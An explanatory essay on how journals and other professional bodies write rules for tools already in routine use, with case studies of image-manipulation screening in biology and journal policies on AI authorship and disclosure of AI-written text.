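# How professional bodies write rules for a technology already in routine use

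## How professions make rules, and why the rules often come late

A professional body, such as a medical board or bar association, sets and enforces standards for an occupation. Scientific journals and universities do much the same for researchers and students, though they aren't usually called professional bodies. All four make rules about how people may work, including rules about tools. People often start using a tool before those rules are written. Scientists were editing images on computers, lawyers were e-mailing clients, surgeons were removing gallbladders through keyhole incisions and pupils were carrying calculators before the bodies in charge had settled their views on each practice. The same happened with generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, but this time the professions all met the new tool at about the same time, when OpenAI released ChatGPT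 in November 2022.

A retrofitted rule is one that a professional body writes after a technology is already in routine use. By then, the body's members have formed habits, often for good reasons, and sometimes have clients or patients who expect the new way of working. In drug regulation, by contrast, no company may sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it.

### Where the power comes from

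Each of the four bodies controls something that people in its field need. In the United States, a state medical board issues the licence to practise, and treating patients without one is a crime. Bar authorities, backed by the courts, control admission to the legal profession and with it the right of audience, which is the right to speak for a client in court. A university awards degrees. A journal controls only publication, but much of a scientist's career depends on it.

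Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, trace medicine, law, academia and the clergy in Europe back to the nineteenth century or earlier, and find in them many features of medieval craft guilds. A licence alone does not make an occupation a profession. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), pointed out that beauticians have licences and estate agents have codes of ethics. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he argues that abstract knowledge distinguishes professions, because an occupation based on general theory can redefine its problems, keep outsiders from doing its work and take on new tasks.

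Meyer and Rowan (1977) observed in *Institutionalized Organizations* that society controls professions through licensing, certifying and schooling as well as by inspecting their work. This affects how professional bodies can regulate tools, because some bodies see much less of the work than others. A medical board examines a doctor closely before licensing her, but sees little of what she does afterwards unless a patient complains. It has few checkpoints, where work must be submitted to the body and someone there can look at it. Journals and universities have many, since every paper is submitted and every student hands in work for marking. Lawyers fall in between because a judge reads what they file, but nobody outside the firm reads the rest.

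The instruments differ in force and speed. A binding rule, such as a bar's rules of professional conduct, has the most force because breaking it can end a career. It is also slow to adopt, since drafts go out for comment, committees vote, and in most American states the highest court must approve the text. An advisory opinion takes less time. A committee explains how it applies the existing rules to a new situation, and a lawyer who follows the opinion has a good defence against a later complaint, though a court may interpret the rules differently. Guidance recommends a practice and attaches no penalty of its own. Accreditation applies to hospitals, law schools and training programmes rather than to individuals, and they lose their standing if they fail the accreditor's conditions. Discipline ranges from a private reprimand to the loss of a licence, the retraction of a paper or expulsion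 from a university, and it usually begins with a complaint.

### Why the rules come late

The best-known explanation for why rules come late, called Collingridge's dilemma, comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

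A technology becomes hard to control because it is entrenched. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how a technology attracts groups with an interest in its continued use. The benefits tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms are unexpected, delayed and spread thinly. A lawyer who drafts a letter in ten minutes keeps the time she saves, but an eventual mistake harms the client and, to a lesser degree, the reputation of lawyers. In one respect a professional body has an easier task than a government, since it has to regulate only how its members use a product, not the manufacturer. But the bar association members who use the technology also vote, pay fees and sit on the drafting committee, so the entrenched interest is inside the association.

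Lawyers more often speak of the pacing problem, a phrase popularized largely by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. Technology speeds up while legislatures, agencies and courts keep their old pace or slow down, leaving some rules out of date and some activities with no rules at all. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, the same idea, but the two differ. If slowness were the only problem, a committee that met every week would solve it. On Collingridge's account, that committee would still be making rules without knowing the technology's effects, and might forbid something harmless or approve something that later turns out badly.

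*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but less disabling in practice than its starkest versions suggest. Regulators began cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they did catch up. Control worked best where a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. It was harder where the way it caused harm was also new, where the danger lay in how people responded to the innovation, and where the technology was a diffuse capability that nobody could define well.

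Generative AI fits that last description closely, but some of the harm it does in professional work is old. Judges dealt with false statements in court papers, and editors with fabricated data, long before software could produce either, which gives professional bodies a head start that Collingridge's account leaves out. Catching up also works only if the damage done in the meantime is bearable. The article makes this point about ecosystems, which may collapse before regulators act, but it applies to professions too, since a surgeon cannot always repair an injury the way a journal can retract a paper.

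Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma constantly and engage much less with the remedies. Collingridge wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that people keep looking for their own mistakes and can correct them without ruinous expense. He also wanted to keep a range of technical options open so that nobody depends on just one. For a rule-maker, this would favour guidance with a review date over a permanent code. It is also a reason to keep the older skill in use until the new tool's faults are known.

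Besides ignorance and habit, competition for work can delay rules. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), Abbott argued that control of work is central to how professions develop, and that competition between professions for that work is the determining fact in their history. A tool that lets outsiders or clients do part of the job threatens that control. A rule about the tool is therefore often also a claim about who may do the work, and it can be hard to tell from the text whether a profession is protecting the public or its own control of the work.

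Members of a profession do not always want the same thing. In *Professionalism and Monopoly of Expertise*, Shamir studied how American lawyers responded to the expansion of federal agencies under the New Deal between 1933 and 1937, starting from the premise that lawyers of different standing would respond differently. Elite lawyers paid considerable attention to changes that affected law as a system of knowledge. Solo practitioners may have been more concerned with making a living. A professional body whose members disagree this much will be slow to adopt a rule, or will adopt one vague enough for all of them to accept.

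### Rules for show

Some rules are paper rules, which a body adopts formally while everyday practice carries on as before. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan, who argued roughly that organisations need legitimacy to attract money, members and public support. Organisations gain legitimacy by having the offices, policies and programmes that society expects of them, whether or not these improve the work. But such structures are general and the work is particular, so the two often clash. Close inspection would only make public what Meyer and Rowan called "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency", so the organisation keeps the structure, inspects lightly and trusts its people to do the work. They named this gap between formal structure and actual work decoupling.

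They expected it to be widest where outsiders find the product hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car and a court can condemn it, but a high school graduate is harder to discredit. Their main examples include schools and hospitals, so the prediction applies to two of the four professions discussed here. The paper is theoretical, and other researchers had to test its predictions.

Decoupling is more than plain hypocrisy, because it spares an organisation many quarrels and lets practitioners do the sensible thing when a general rule fits the case badly. The trouble for retrofitted rules is that when a new tool reaches the news, a professional body has a strong incentive to adopt a policy and a much weaker one to find out whether anybody follows it.

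### Did the rule change anything?

A retrofitted rule can be judged by its effect and its legitimacy. Effect is harder to define, because it can mean changed behaviour or reduced harm. For this reason, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) revised Meyer and Rowan's idea of a gap between policy and practice. It added a gap between means and ends, where people follow a policy faithfully but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies this distinction to corporate social responsibility and calls for research that traces the consequences for the environment and society. In a profession, a disclosure rule could change behaviour without reducing harm if every author declared their use of AI but the number of errors in print stayed the same.

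Comparing the year before a rule with the year after can mismeasure the rule's effect, because some change might have happened anyway. Take invented citations, which are AI-produced references to cases or papers that do not exist, or false quotations from real ones. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that 20 in every 1,000 court filings contain one before a court adopts a rule, and 10 in every 1,000 do afterward. The rule seems to have halved the problem. But suppose the figure fell from 20 to 12 over the same period in comparable courts with no rule, because the software improved and lawyers had read about other lawyers' embarrassments. The estimated effect of the rule is then a reduction of only 2 filings in 1,000, and even that assumes the two groups of courts would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

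The opposite error is also possible. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10% of filings and 5% of those contain an invented citation, or 5 in every 1,000 filings overall. A year after the rule, they use it for 40% of filings and 2% of those contain one, or 8 in every 1,000 overall. The overall rate has risen even though each filing prepared with AI is less than half as likely to contain an invented citation.

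Timing also distorts estimates of a rule's effect. Professional bodies tend to act just after a scandal, when the numbers are unusually bad and would probably have improved anyway. A new rule also prompts people to look for breaches, so recorded cases can rise while actual ones fall. A comparison with similar people who had no rule is therefore much more informative than a comparison of cases before and after the rule. Without such a comparison group, often nobody knows whether the rule worked.

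### Did people accept it?

A rule has legitimacy when the people it governs and the public it protects accept it as fair and properly made. The wider concept comes from organisation theory. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguished three forms: pragmatic, when an organisation serves its audience's interests; moral, when the audience approves of it; and cognitive, when the audience takes it for granted. *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016), by Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues including Suchman, reduced the concept to perceived appropriateness and sorted organisations into four states: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. In their view, an accepted organisation, which nobody has recently thought to question, is more secure than a proper one, which has just passed a deliberate review.

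Even a rule-maker that can punish has reason to care about legitimacy. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, the psychologist Tyler (2009) collected evidence that punishment works poorly. The likelihood of punishment influences people more than its severity, so the authority must be able to find offenders, who hide what they do. This is hard for a body with few checkpoints. Tyler's alternative is legitimacy, by which he means that people feel obliged to obey even when nobody is watching. They feel this largely because the procedure is fair, meaning that they had a say and the decision-maker was neutral, open and respectful.

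Much of his evidence concerns the police. Among Australian drink-drivers, 3.3% of those who viewed the law as more legitimate were rearrested within two years, compared with 15.6% of those who viewed it as less legitimate. A questionnaire study of 540 corporate bankers is closer to the professions. It compared legitimacy with a calculation of risks and gains, and found that legitimacy was central to whether the bankers complied with workplace rules, deferred to them voluntarily and cooperated.

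These are correlations, however, and people who are inclined to obey may also be inclined to think well of authority. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), Nagin and Telep looked for proof in the policing research that fairer treatment causes people to break the law less. They had not found it in 2017, and they reached much the same conclusion in 2020, despite some encouraging results on officers' attitudes and public opinion of the police. Legitimacy probably helps a rule to work, and it matters in its own right, but a rule's legitimacy is not evidence that it works.

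Few bodies survey their members on whether a rule is fair, so the evidence is usually indirect. Open defiance is the clearest sign that members object to a rule. Successful appeals suggest that the body applied the rule badly or had no authority to make it, and if the body withdraws the rule itself, that suggests the objections had merit. Complaints need to be sorted by type. Deephouse and colleagues repeat an older distinction between challenges to performance (the organisation fails to do its job) and challenges to values (it is doing the wrong job). A body can more easily answer complaints that a rule works badly than complaints that it should not have made one at all.

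A lack of appeals is weak evidence that a rule works. A rule that exists only on paper may go unchallenged because it requires nothing of anyone. The public and the profession can also disagree about a rule, as when patients see self-protection in one that suits doctors well.

### What bodies do

Seven strategies recur across the professions, and a body often combines several.

- A ban keeps the tool out of the work, so that the harm it might do never arises.
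- A disclosure rule permits the tool on condition that people declare its use, which lets an editor, judge, patient or examiner weigh the work accordingly.
- Extension of an existing duty applies an old obligation, such as competence or confidentiality, to the new tool. Members already know the duty, and the body has no new rule to draft.
- Detection looks for traces of forbidden or undeclared use in the finished work. An AI detector, for instance, is software that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. The prospect of discovery should deter people from trying.
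- Inspection at a checkpoint examines the work itself for faults, whatever tool produced them, before it goes any further.
- Certified training makes proof of skill a condition of using the tool, on the theory that most of the harm comes from beginners.
- Redesign of the task alters the work until the tool either gives no unfair advantage or becomes part of what the work is for, as when an examiner questions a student aloud about an essay.

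## Journals and digitally altered images

Much of the evidence in cell biology comes as pictures. In a Western blot, for example, a researcher spreads the proteins in a sample along a gel by weight, then adds an antibody, a molecule that should stick to only one of them. That protein shows up as a band, which is darker when there is more of it. Readers weren't in the laboratory, so they have to trust the picture.

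Biologists used to get clean pictures by taking repeated exposures until one came out well. Photoshop and similar programs, which spread through laboratories in the 1990s, let them clean up a picture with a few clicks instead, as a feature in Nature (2005) described. Journals were slow to write rules about such editing. In 1992 the publications board of *Molecular and Cellular Biology* told authors to name the hardware and software behind any computer-generated figure, an early disclosure rule. But scientists still had very few written guidelines in 2001, according to the University of Arizona's *Digital Image Ethics*.

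The US Office of Research Integrity polices misconduct in federally funded biomedical research. Disputed images figured in 2.5% of the allegations it examined in 1989–90 and nearly 26% in 2001. Young (2008) reported in *Journals Find Fakery in Many Images Submitted to Support Research* that they figured in 44% of its cases by 2005–06. Part of the rise may be because it is easier to prove that a band in an image was copied than that a number was invented.

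### The check at the *Journal of Cell Biology*

The *Journal of Cell Biology* switched to electronic submission in December 2001. According to Tompa, in *Finding the false*, one of the first manuscripts submitted this way contained unusable PowerPoint images, and the managing editor, Mike Rossner, found altered figures while reformatting them. In *Figure manipulation*, Rossner (2002) worried mainly that reviewers would catch fewer altered images, and less that authors were altering more. Most reviewers read printouts, which hide marks that are visible on a screen. From September 2002, specialists examined the image files of every accepted paper and asked the authors for their original data if anything looked wrong.

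The Council of Science Editors' *3.4 Digital Images and Misconduct* presents the journal's short rules as a model. Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or add any single feature of an image. They may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance if they apply the change to the whole image and lose no information from the original. If they join pieces from different gels or exposures, they must show the join, for instance with a dividing line. The journal may revoke a paper's acceptance if the author cannot produce the original data on request.

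Most of these rules extended an existing duty to report data honestly. Researchers had long cut up paper photographs of gels and glued the strips side by side, which usually left a visible black line, and the rule on joins required the same line in digital images. The ban on tidying images required a bigger change in habits. It was justified because a smudge or a faint extra band may be a real protein that another scientist would recognise.

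The inspectors worked by eye, using ordinary Photoshop adjustments to bring out pasted edges and repeated patterns. Rossner (2007), in *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*, demonstrated the method on a fraudulent stem-cell paper by the South Korean researcher Woo Suk Hwang, which *Science* had published. A simple change of tonal range showed that two pictures, supposedly of different cell lines, were the same. The editor-in-chief of *Science* had maintained that such checks would not have caught the problems.

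Rossner estimated in 2005 that about 20% of accepted papers had at least one figure that the authors had to remake. UPI's *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006) reported that 25% of all papers accepted since 2002 had broken the rules. Most authors resolved the problem by sending their originals, and the journal's editor, Ira Mellman, said that 1% of cases involved fraud. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on* guide to image manipulation, the journal revoked an acceptance if four editors agreed that the manipulation put the paper's conclusions in doubt, and it did not investigate intent.

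Young reported that by 2008 the editors had questioned 250 papers and rejected 25 of them. If those 25 were about 1% of accepted papers, the editors had checked about 2,500 papers and questioned a tenth of them, so the count of 250 probably leaves out minor breaches.

After four years of checking, the 25% figure had "held steady over time", according to a *Science* news report quoted in Overcoming Bias' *See, But Don't Believe*. Authors kept submitting rule-breaking figures at the same rate, though the rule was well publicised, and the journal kept catching them. The check seems to have changed what the journal printed far more than what laboratories did.

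Ignorance explains some of this. Nature described a 2003 paper in another journal for which a postdoctoral researcher, Motoshi Sawada, had pasted bands from one place to another. "I thought that it was acceptable," he said, and the original data supported his conclusions. Young found that researchers who objected to screening mostly feared false accusations and delay. One laboratory head had a friend who was wrongly accused and had to prove that his image was genuine. In Deephouse and colleagues' terms, these objections are challenges to performance, and they don't dispute the journal's right to check.

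When a committee reviewing the Hwang affair advised *Science* to give "special scrutiny" to papers that might damage its reputation, Rossner replied that editors should hold every paper to the same standard.

### Rules without checks

Rossner complained in 2007 that many other journals had put the standards in their instructions to authors, but that most did no routine screening. He called this "a fraud on the community" because readers would assume that somebody had checked the images. *Science* was an exception because it adopted the guidelines and had Rossner's screener train its staff.

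The *Nature* research journals checked two randomly chosen papers per issue, and by 2008 they had rejected none as a result. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* sent 20 to 30 suspect papers a year through commercial screening software at $30 each, because it could not afford to send them all. In 2008, Rockefeller University Press, which publishes the *Journal of Cell Biology*, tested that software on 22 images that human inspectors had found to be manipulated. The software detected manipulation in 10 of them.

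Cost was a weaker reason for journals not to screen images than it seems. One employee screened the images in the roughly 800 papers a year that the *Journal of Cell Biology* and its two sister journals accepted.

Patchy enforcement also lets papers rejected by one journal appear in another. The *Journal of Cell Biology* revoked its acceptance of one paper, and a journal overseas then published it with the same problems. A strict journal can therefore keep such papers out of its own pages without much changing the literature as a whole.

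### Does screening explain the difference?

The best-known evidence that screening works comes from *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016). Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, checked by eye 20,621 papers that mentioned Western blots, published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014, for images that appeared twice in the same paper under different descriptions. Her two co-authors reviewed each suspected case, and all three had to agree.

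Bik and colleagues found duplicated images in 782 papers, or 3.8%. In 230 of these an image simply appeared twice, which could easily be a mistake. In 356 someone had shifted, rotated or flipped the copy, and in 196 the image showed signs of alteration. The rate stayed below 2% until 2002, reached 3.6% in 2003 and remained around 4% afterwards. Among journals it ranged from 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology* to 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, and Bik and colleagues took the low figure as a sign that screening had been effective.

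The 0.3% figure represents at most three papers, because the study included between 77 and 1,070 papers from each journal other than *PLoS One*. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the low rate. Even if the figure represents only one paper, the sample would have been about 330 papers, and at the overall rate about a dozen of those would have had problems.

A better objection is that the *Journal of Cell Biology* differed from the others anyway. It is a selective journal, and Bik and colleagues found somewhat fewer duplications in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Authors may prepare their figures more carefully for such journals. The study also did not measure the number of images per paper, which varies between journals.

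Yet the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s own inspectors kept finding breaches in a fifth to a quarter of accepted papers, so its authors can't have been all that careful. This only partly answers the objection, because most of those breaches were probably of kinds that Bik and colleagues did not count. They left out undeclared joins and tidied backgrounds, for example, which the journal would not have accepted. The two figures therefore don't show a fall from 25% to 0.3%.

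*Molecular and Cellular Biology* is a useful comparison because it covers a similar field and, as The Scientist reported, had also screened submissions for manipulation for years before it stepped up its search for duplications. In *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, Bik, Fang and colleagues (2018) examined 960 of the journal's papers from 2009 to 2016 and found duplicated images in 59, or 6.1%. The screening did not produce a low rate, perhaps because it was aimed at other faults.

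Screening probably accounts for much of the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s lower rate of duplicated images, since its staff caught duplicates before publication. How much is uncertain, because the 2016 data include at most three cases from the journal, too few to show whether its rate fell after 2002.

### The cost of checking early and late

The 2018 study also measured the work involved. The 59 papers led to 42 corrections and 5 retractions, and the journal took no action on the other 12. Each of the 59 took an average of six hours of staff time. The journal then tried screening accepted papers before publication, and in two months it found image problems in 12 of 83. Each of those 12 took about 30 minutes to deal with.

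The twelvefold saving is probably an overestimate, because a journal also has to check the papers without problems. The check at the *Journal of Cell Biology* added about half an hour to each paper. At that rate, 83 papers would take about 41 hours, or three and a half hours for each of the 12 problems found, which is still less than six hours.

A journal that doesn't check images, however, spends the six hours only when somebody complains, so an understaffed editor has a reason not to check. Readers are then left with the faulty images. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) found such problems in 40% of the papers it examined on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, and found that publishers rarely corrected them.

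### Software takes over the search

Software has since made it much easier to search for duplicates. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, tested a program called Imagetwin on accepted papers at all 15 of its journals between March 2023 and March 2024. Imagetwin compares the pixels of a manuscript's images with each other and with a database of published images. A specialist then checked each match in Photoshop by subtracting one image from the other, which leaves solid black if they are identical.

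The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had concerns about 410 of the 2,627 papers it screened, according to Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*. Of these, 248 involved duplication, and the society's other checks found undeclared joins in 125 and selective enhancement in 37. Most authors had made mistakes, such as leaving a placeholder image in a figure, and the society withdrew only six acceptances. Staff also reported that most authors were grateful to hear of a problem before publication, though authors may be more likely to express gratitude while their papers are on hold.

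Chaturvedi and colleagues concluded that duplication had not become more common since 2016, because 248 of the 6,416 papers the journals accepted (3.9%) contained it. But Imagetwin screened only 2,627 of those papers, and the rate among them was 9.4%. Neither figure is really comparable with the 3.8% from 2016, which counted faults that remained in published papers.

During the pilot, the program found problems only in photographic images such as blots and micrographs, and could not check graphs or drawings. The society now screens papers when authors submit revisions, so that it no longer has to withdraw acceptances.

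Large publishers have followed. *Science* announced in 2024 that it would use a rival program, Proofig. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* has used Proofig since July 2021, and its rejections over images rose from 1% to 3%, according to the vendor's own page, *How Academic Fraud is Undermining Research Integrity*. MDPI is also introducing Proofig at selected journals. Information Today's *Wiley strengthens its research integrity efforts for images* reported that Wiley has built Imagetwin into its publishing platform, and Silverchair (2026) announced in April that Imagetwin would be available inside ScholarOne, a widely used submission system. With the software this widely available, journals have much less reason to cite cost for not screening images.

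### Images with no original

In 2008 Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped journals detect tampering, said of people who cut and pasted images that "there's always going to be some trace left behind". But an image generator can produce a blot that nobody has published, so a search for copies has nothing to match.

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested how convincing AI-altered research images are. They took 52 real images of blots and mouse tumours from published studies and asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 in plain language to change the result, for example by reversing a protein's trend while keeping the background. A usable forgery took five to ten attempts on average. They then showed the real and forged images to 24 researchers with doctorates who regularly review papers.

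The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best of three commercial AI-image detectors scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Luo and colleagues kept only successful forgeries, as someone committing fraud would, and gave the reviewers no training. They tested general-purpose detectors, not specialist tools such as Proofig or Imagetwin, which might perform differently.

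Detectors built for other pictures do even worse on scientific ones. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, tested nine on a large collection of real and AI-made figures, and none recognised more than about 15% of the fakes. Training on scientific figures helped, but the gains did not carry over well to other generators. One detector trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana recognised 97.6% of that generator's output but only 28.4% of the figures made with OpenAI's. A journal would have to retrain its detector for each new generator, and would always be somewhat behind.

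Major publishers have begun to restrict or ban AI-generated figures, though many allow AI-written text if authors declare it. Neither reviewers nor software can reliably detect AI-generated figures, so the restrictions depend heavily on authors' honesty.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals demand original, uncropped images, as the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* has done for blots since 2012. This would stop a careless forger, though a generator may be able to produce a plausible uncropped blot too. They also want reviewers to ask whether the biology makes sense. That check works however the image was made, and people outside the journals already do it. In November 2026, Chinese readers noticed that a ruler in a published cancer paper had 12 divisions to the centimetre and suspected that the image was AI-generated (熊 and 冯, *医学实验图片疑似AI生成？*, *Beijing News*, 2026). The lead author's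 hospital is investigating.

Sholto David, a British investigator of research misconduct, searched more systematically. He listed 20 common laboratory cell lines that each lack a working gene for a particular protein, then looked for papers that reported finding that protein in those cells. He found 221, according to *科学“侦探”在数百篇论文中发现“不可能出现的蛋白质*, a report in *China Science Daily* (文, 2026). Journals have retracted at least five and corrected three. Some of the papers may be forgeries, but David also considers honest explanations, including contaminated cells and antibodies that stick to the wrong protein.

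Richardson (2026), in *At least 15 companies are selling antibodies using faked validation data*, counted more than 18,000 manipulated images in antibody suppliers' catalogues, where they are meant to show that the products work. No journal inspects those catalogues, and a researcher who trusts one can unknowingly submit an unaltered image of the wrong protein.

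## Journals and AI-written text

When ChatGPT arrived, journals could not simply extend their image checks to text. An editor who doubts a blot can ask for the original scan, but a paragraph usually has no original, and nobody can tell from the page who composed it. Journals began instead with the narrower question of whether a chatbot could be listed as an author.

### Chatbots as authors

By late January 2023, chatbots had at least four authorship credits (Stokel-Walker, *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, 2023). ChatGPT was one of twelve authors of a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) about medical education. The head of a drug-discovery company deliberately credited it in the journal *Oncoscience*. The editor of *Nurse Education in Practice* said its credit on an editorial was an oversight that he would correct. The fourth paper credited GPT-3, an older model. One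 journal rejected that paper, and a second accepted it with the AI still listed as an author.

*Science* adopted the strictest policy. In *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, published on 26 January, its editor-in-chief, Thorp (2023), barred both chatbot authors and chatbot-written text. The new policy, reproduced in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), banned AI-generated words, figures and images, and treated a breach as misconduct on a par with altering images or plagiarism. *Nature* also refused to accept AI authors, but it let researchers use the tools if they documented this in the methods or acknowledgements.

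Most journals followed *Nature*. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors on misconduct, published its position on 13 February. COPE (2023) ruled out AI authors, asked people to state which tool they had used and how, and held them fully responsible for the whole manuscript, including the parts a tool had produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, adopted much the same position that year.

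*Science* lifted its ban on 16 November 2023, after less than ten months. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported that Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, had begun with a "very restrictive stance" while they watched how scientists responded. They cited changes that ICMJE and other editors' organisations had made. Authors could now use AI-written text if they mentioned it in the cover letter and acknowledgements and gave the full prompt in the methods section. *Science* kept its bans on AI authors and, with some exceptions, AI images. By Collingridge's standard, the ban on text was a good kind of mistake because *Science* could easily reverse it. Editors had also had no reliable way to enforce it.

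The argument against AI authors is that an author must be accountable for the work. Matt Hodgkinson of the UK Research Integrity Office told Stokel-Walker that a co-author has to make a significant scholarly contribution, which a chatbot might manage, and must also agree to be an author and take responsibility for at least that part of the work. A chatbot can't give that agreement or take that responsibility. COPE added that software is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. If the data turn out to be wrong, an editor needs a person who can explain them and whom an employer can discipline.

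The argument against listing a chatbot as an author does not depend on how well it writes, so better models do not weaken it. But if a chatbot did much of the work, a list of only human names gives those people credit they did not earn. Journals address this by requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. The Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, a Stanford event, instead required papers to list an AI as first author.

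Agreement came easily because the ban on AI authors extended an existing duty and burdened almost nobody. The ban is also easy to enforce, as the author list is at the top of the paper. Manusights, a company that sells services to authors, read 49 policies covering 100 journals in October 2026. According to its *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), 45 ruled out AI authors and the other four did not address the matter. Forty-four of the policies required disclosure.

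### What authors must declare

The policies agree much less on what counts as use. ICMJE revised its recommendations in January 2026, and its *Use of AI by Authors* now asks authors to describe any AI assistance in both the cover letter and the paper. Failure to do so "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". The publisher Elsevier asks for a separate section and supplies a model statement in which authors name the tool, give their reason for using it and accept full responsibility for the content.

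A Spanish-speaking chemist who asks a chatbot to improve the English in her discussion section must declare it if she submits to a Royal Society journal. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* covers language editing, and the journal may retract an article if undeclared use is discovered later. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* exempts corrections to grammar, spelling and punctuation, but requires her to declare substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organisation of the text. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, only encourages her to be transparent.

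The rules at *Science* are harder to interpret. According to Manusights, the journal exempts editing for clarity of language in its guidance, but in its editorial policies it asks authors to mention any AI they used in the writing. If three journals reject the chemist's paper, she may have to work out a different answer about disclosure for each.

The publishers' trade association, STM, proposed a common classification of AI uses in September 2025. Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* describes a follow-up consultation on a shared standard.

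### Measuring AI text across five million papers

He and Bu (2026), two researchers at Peking University, tested whether these policies had any effect. Their paper, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in February 2026, covers 5,114 journals that rank in the top quarter of their fields by citations. In January 2025, about 70% of them had a policy on authors' use of AI in writing. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI outright and 2 allowed it without a declaration. The other 1,529 journals did not mention it.

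He and Bu then estimated how much AI text had appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. They relied on the fact that chatbots favour certain words. Suppose (again with made-up numbers) that the adjective "pivotal" appears in 1 of every 1,000 abstracts that people write and in 21 of every 1,000 that AI writes. If it appears in 5 of every 1,000 abstracts published in a given month, the simplest explanation is that AI wrote a fifth of them:

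0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5

He and Bu did this with all the adjectives at once, using maximum likelihood estimation to find the share of AI text that made the observed frequencies most likely.

The method works for a large group of papers but not for a single one. In the example, AI wrote 200 of the 1,000 abstracts, but the word appears in only about four of those and in roughly one written by a person. Anyone who used the word to identify AI-written abstracts would miss 98% of them and might accuse someone who wrote their own. Software that judges single texts uses more evidence but still makes mistakes.

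The estimated share of AI text rose steeply from 2023 in journals with and without an AI policy, and monthly growth rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. The share grew fastest in the physical sciences, in journals that make most of their papers free to read, and among authors in countries where English is not the main language. Three other methods, including a list of 110 words typical of AI text, showed the same trend. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimated share is accurate, because any two measures that rise after 2022 will correlate even if one of them gives the wrong level.

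The detection method probably counts some human text as AI text, because scientists in some technical fields write formulaic prose and people writing in a second language can sound like a chatbot. These errors can't easily explain the rise in detected AI text, though, since both groups wrote in much the same way in 2021.

He and Bu also searched the full text of 164,579 papers for declarations. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 declared that AI had helped with the writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. They calculated that in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that declared it.

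### What the study can and cannot show

AI text grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies, but this is weak evidence about whether the rules work. Nearly all the policies allowed authors to use AI if they declared it, so AI text would have grown just as fast even if every author had complied. Only a ban should have slowed it, and the 27 journals with bans were too few for He and Bu to analyse separately.

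Declarations of AI use are a better test of whether a policy makes a difference. About two-thirds of the papers that declared AI use came from journals with a policy. If those journals published about 70% of all the papers, one would expect a similar share even if the policies had no effect.

This comparison is also limited because He and Bu knew which journals had a policy in 2025 but not when each had adopted it. A paper can take many months to get into print, so some papers in the "policy" group must have been written before their journal had a policy, which would hide part of any effect. He and Bu accept that their results "do not necessarily imply that the policies are ineffective".

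The count of 76 is also probably too low. He and Bu counted declarations in the methods and acknowledgements, but Elsevier asks for a separate section, and some journals ask only in the submission system or the cover letter. The word counts cannot distinguish polishing, which many policies exempt, from ghostwriting, which they forbid or at least require authors to declare, so some of the 40 papers for each declaration may have broken no rule.

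The ratio is rough. It implies that AI accounted for about 17% of the text in early 2025, but word counts would be similar whether many authors each used AI a little or a few used it heavily. If light use was common, more than 40 papers used AI for each one that declared it. Bradford reported in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that Alex Glynn, a research-literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, agreed that the true figure was probably higher than the estimate.

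Together, these faults would have to be very large to close the gap. Even if He and Bu had missed nine declarations out of ten, the rate in early 2025 would still have been about 4%.

### Asking on the submission form

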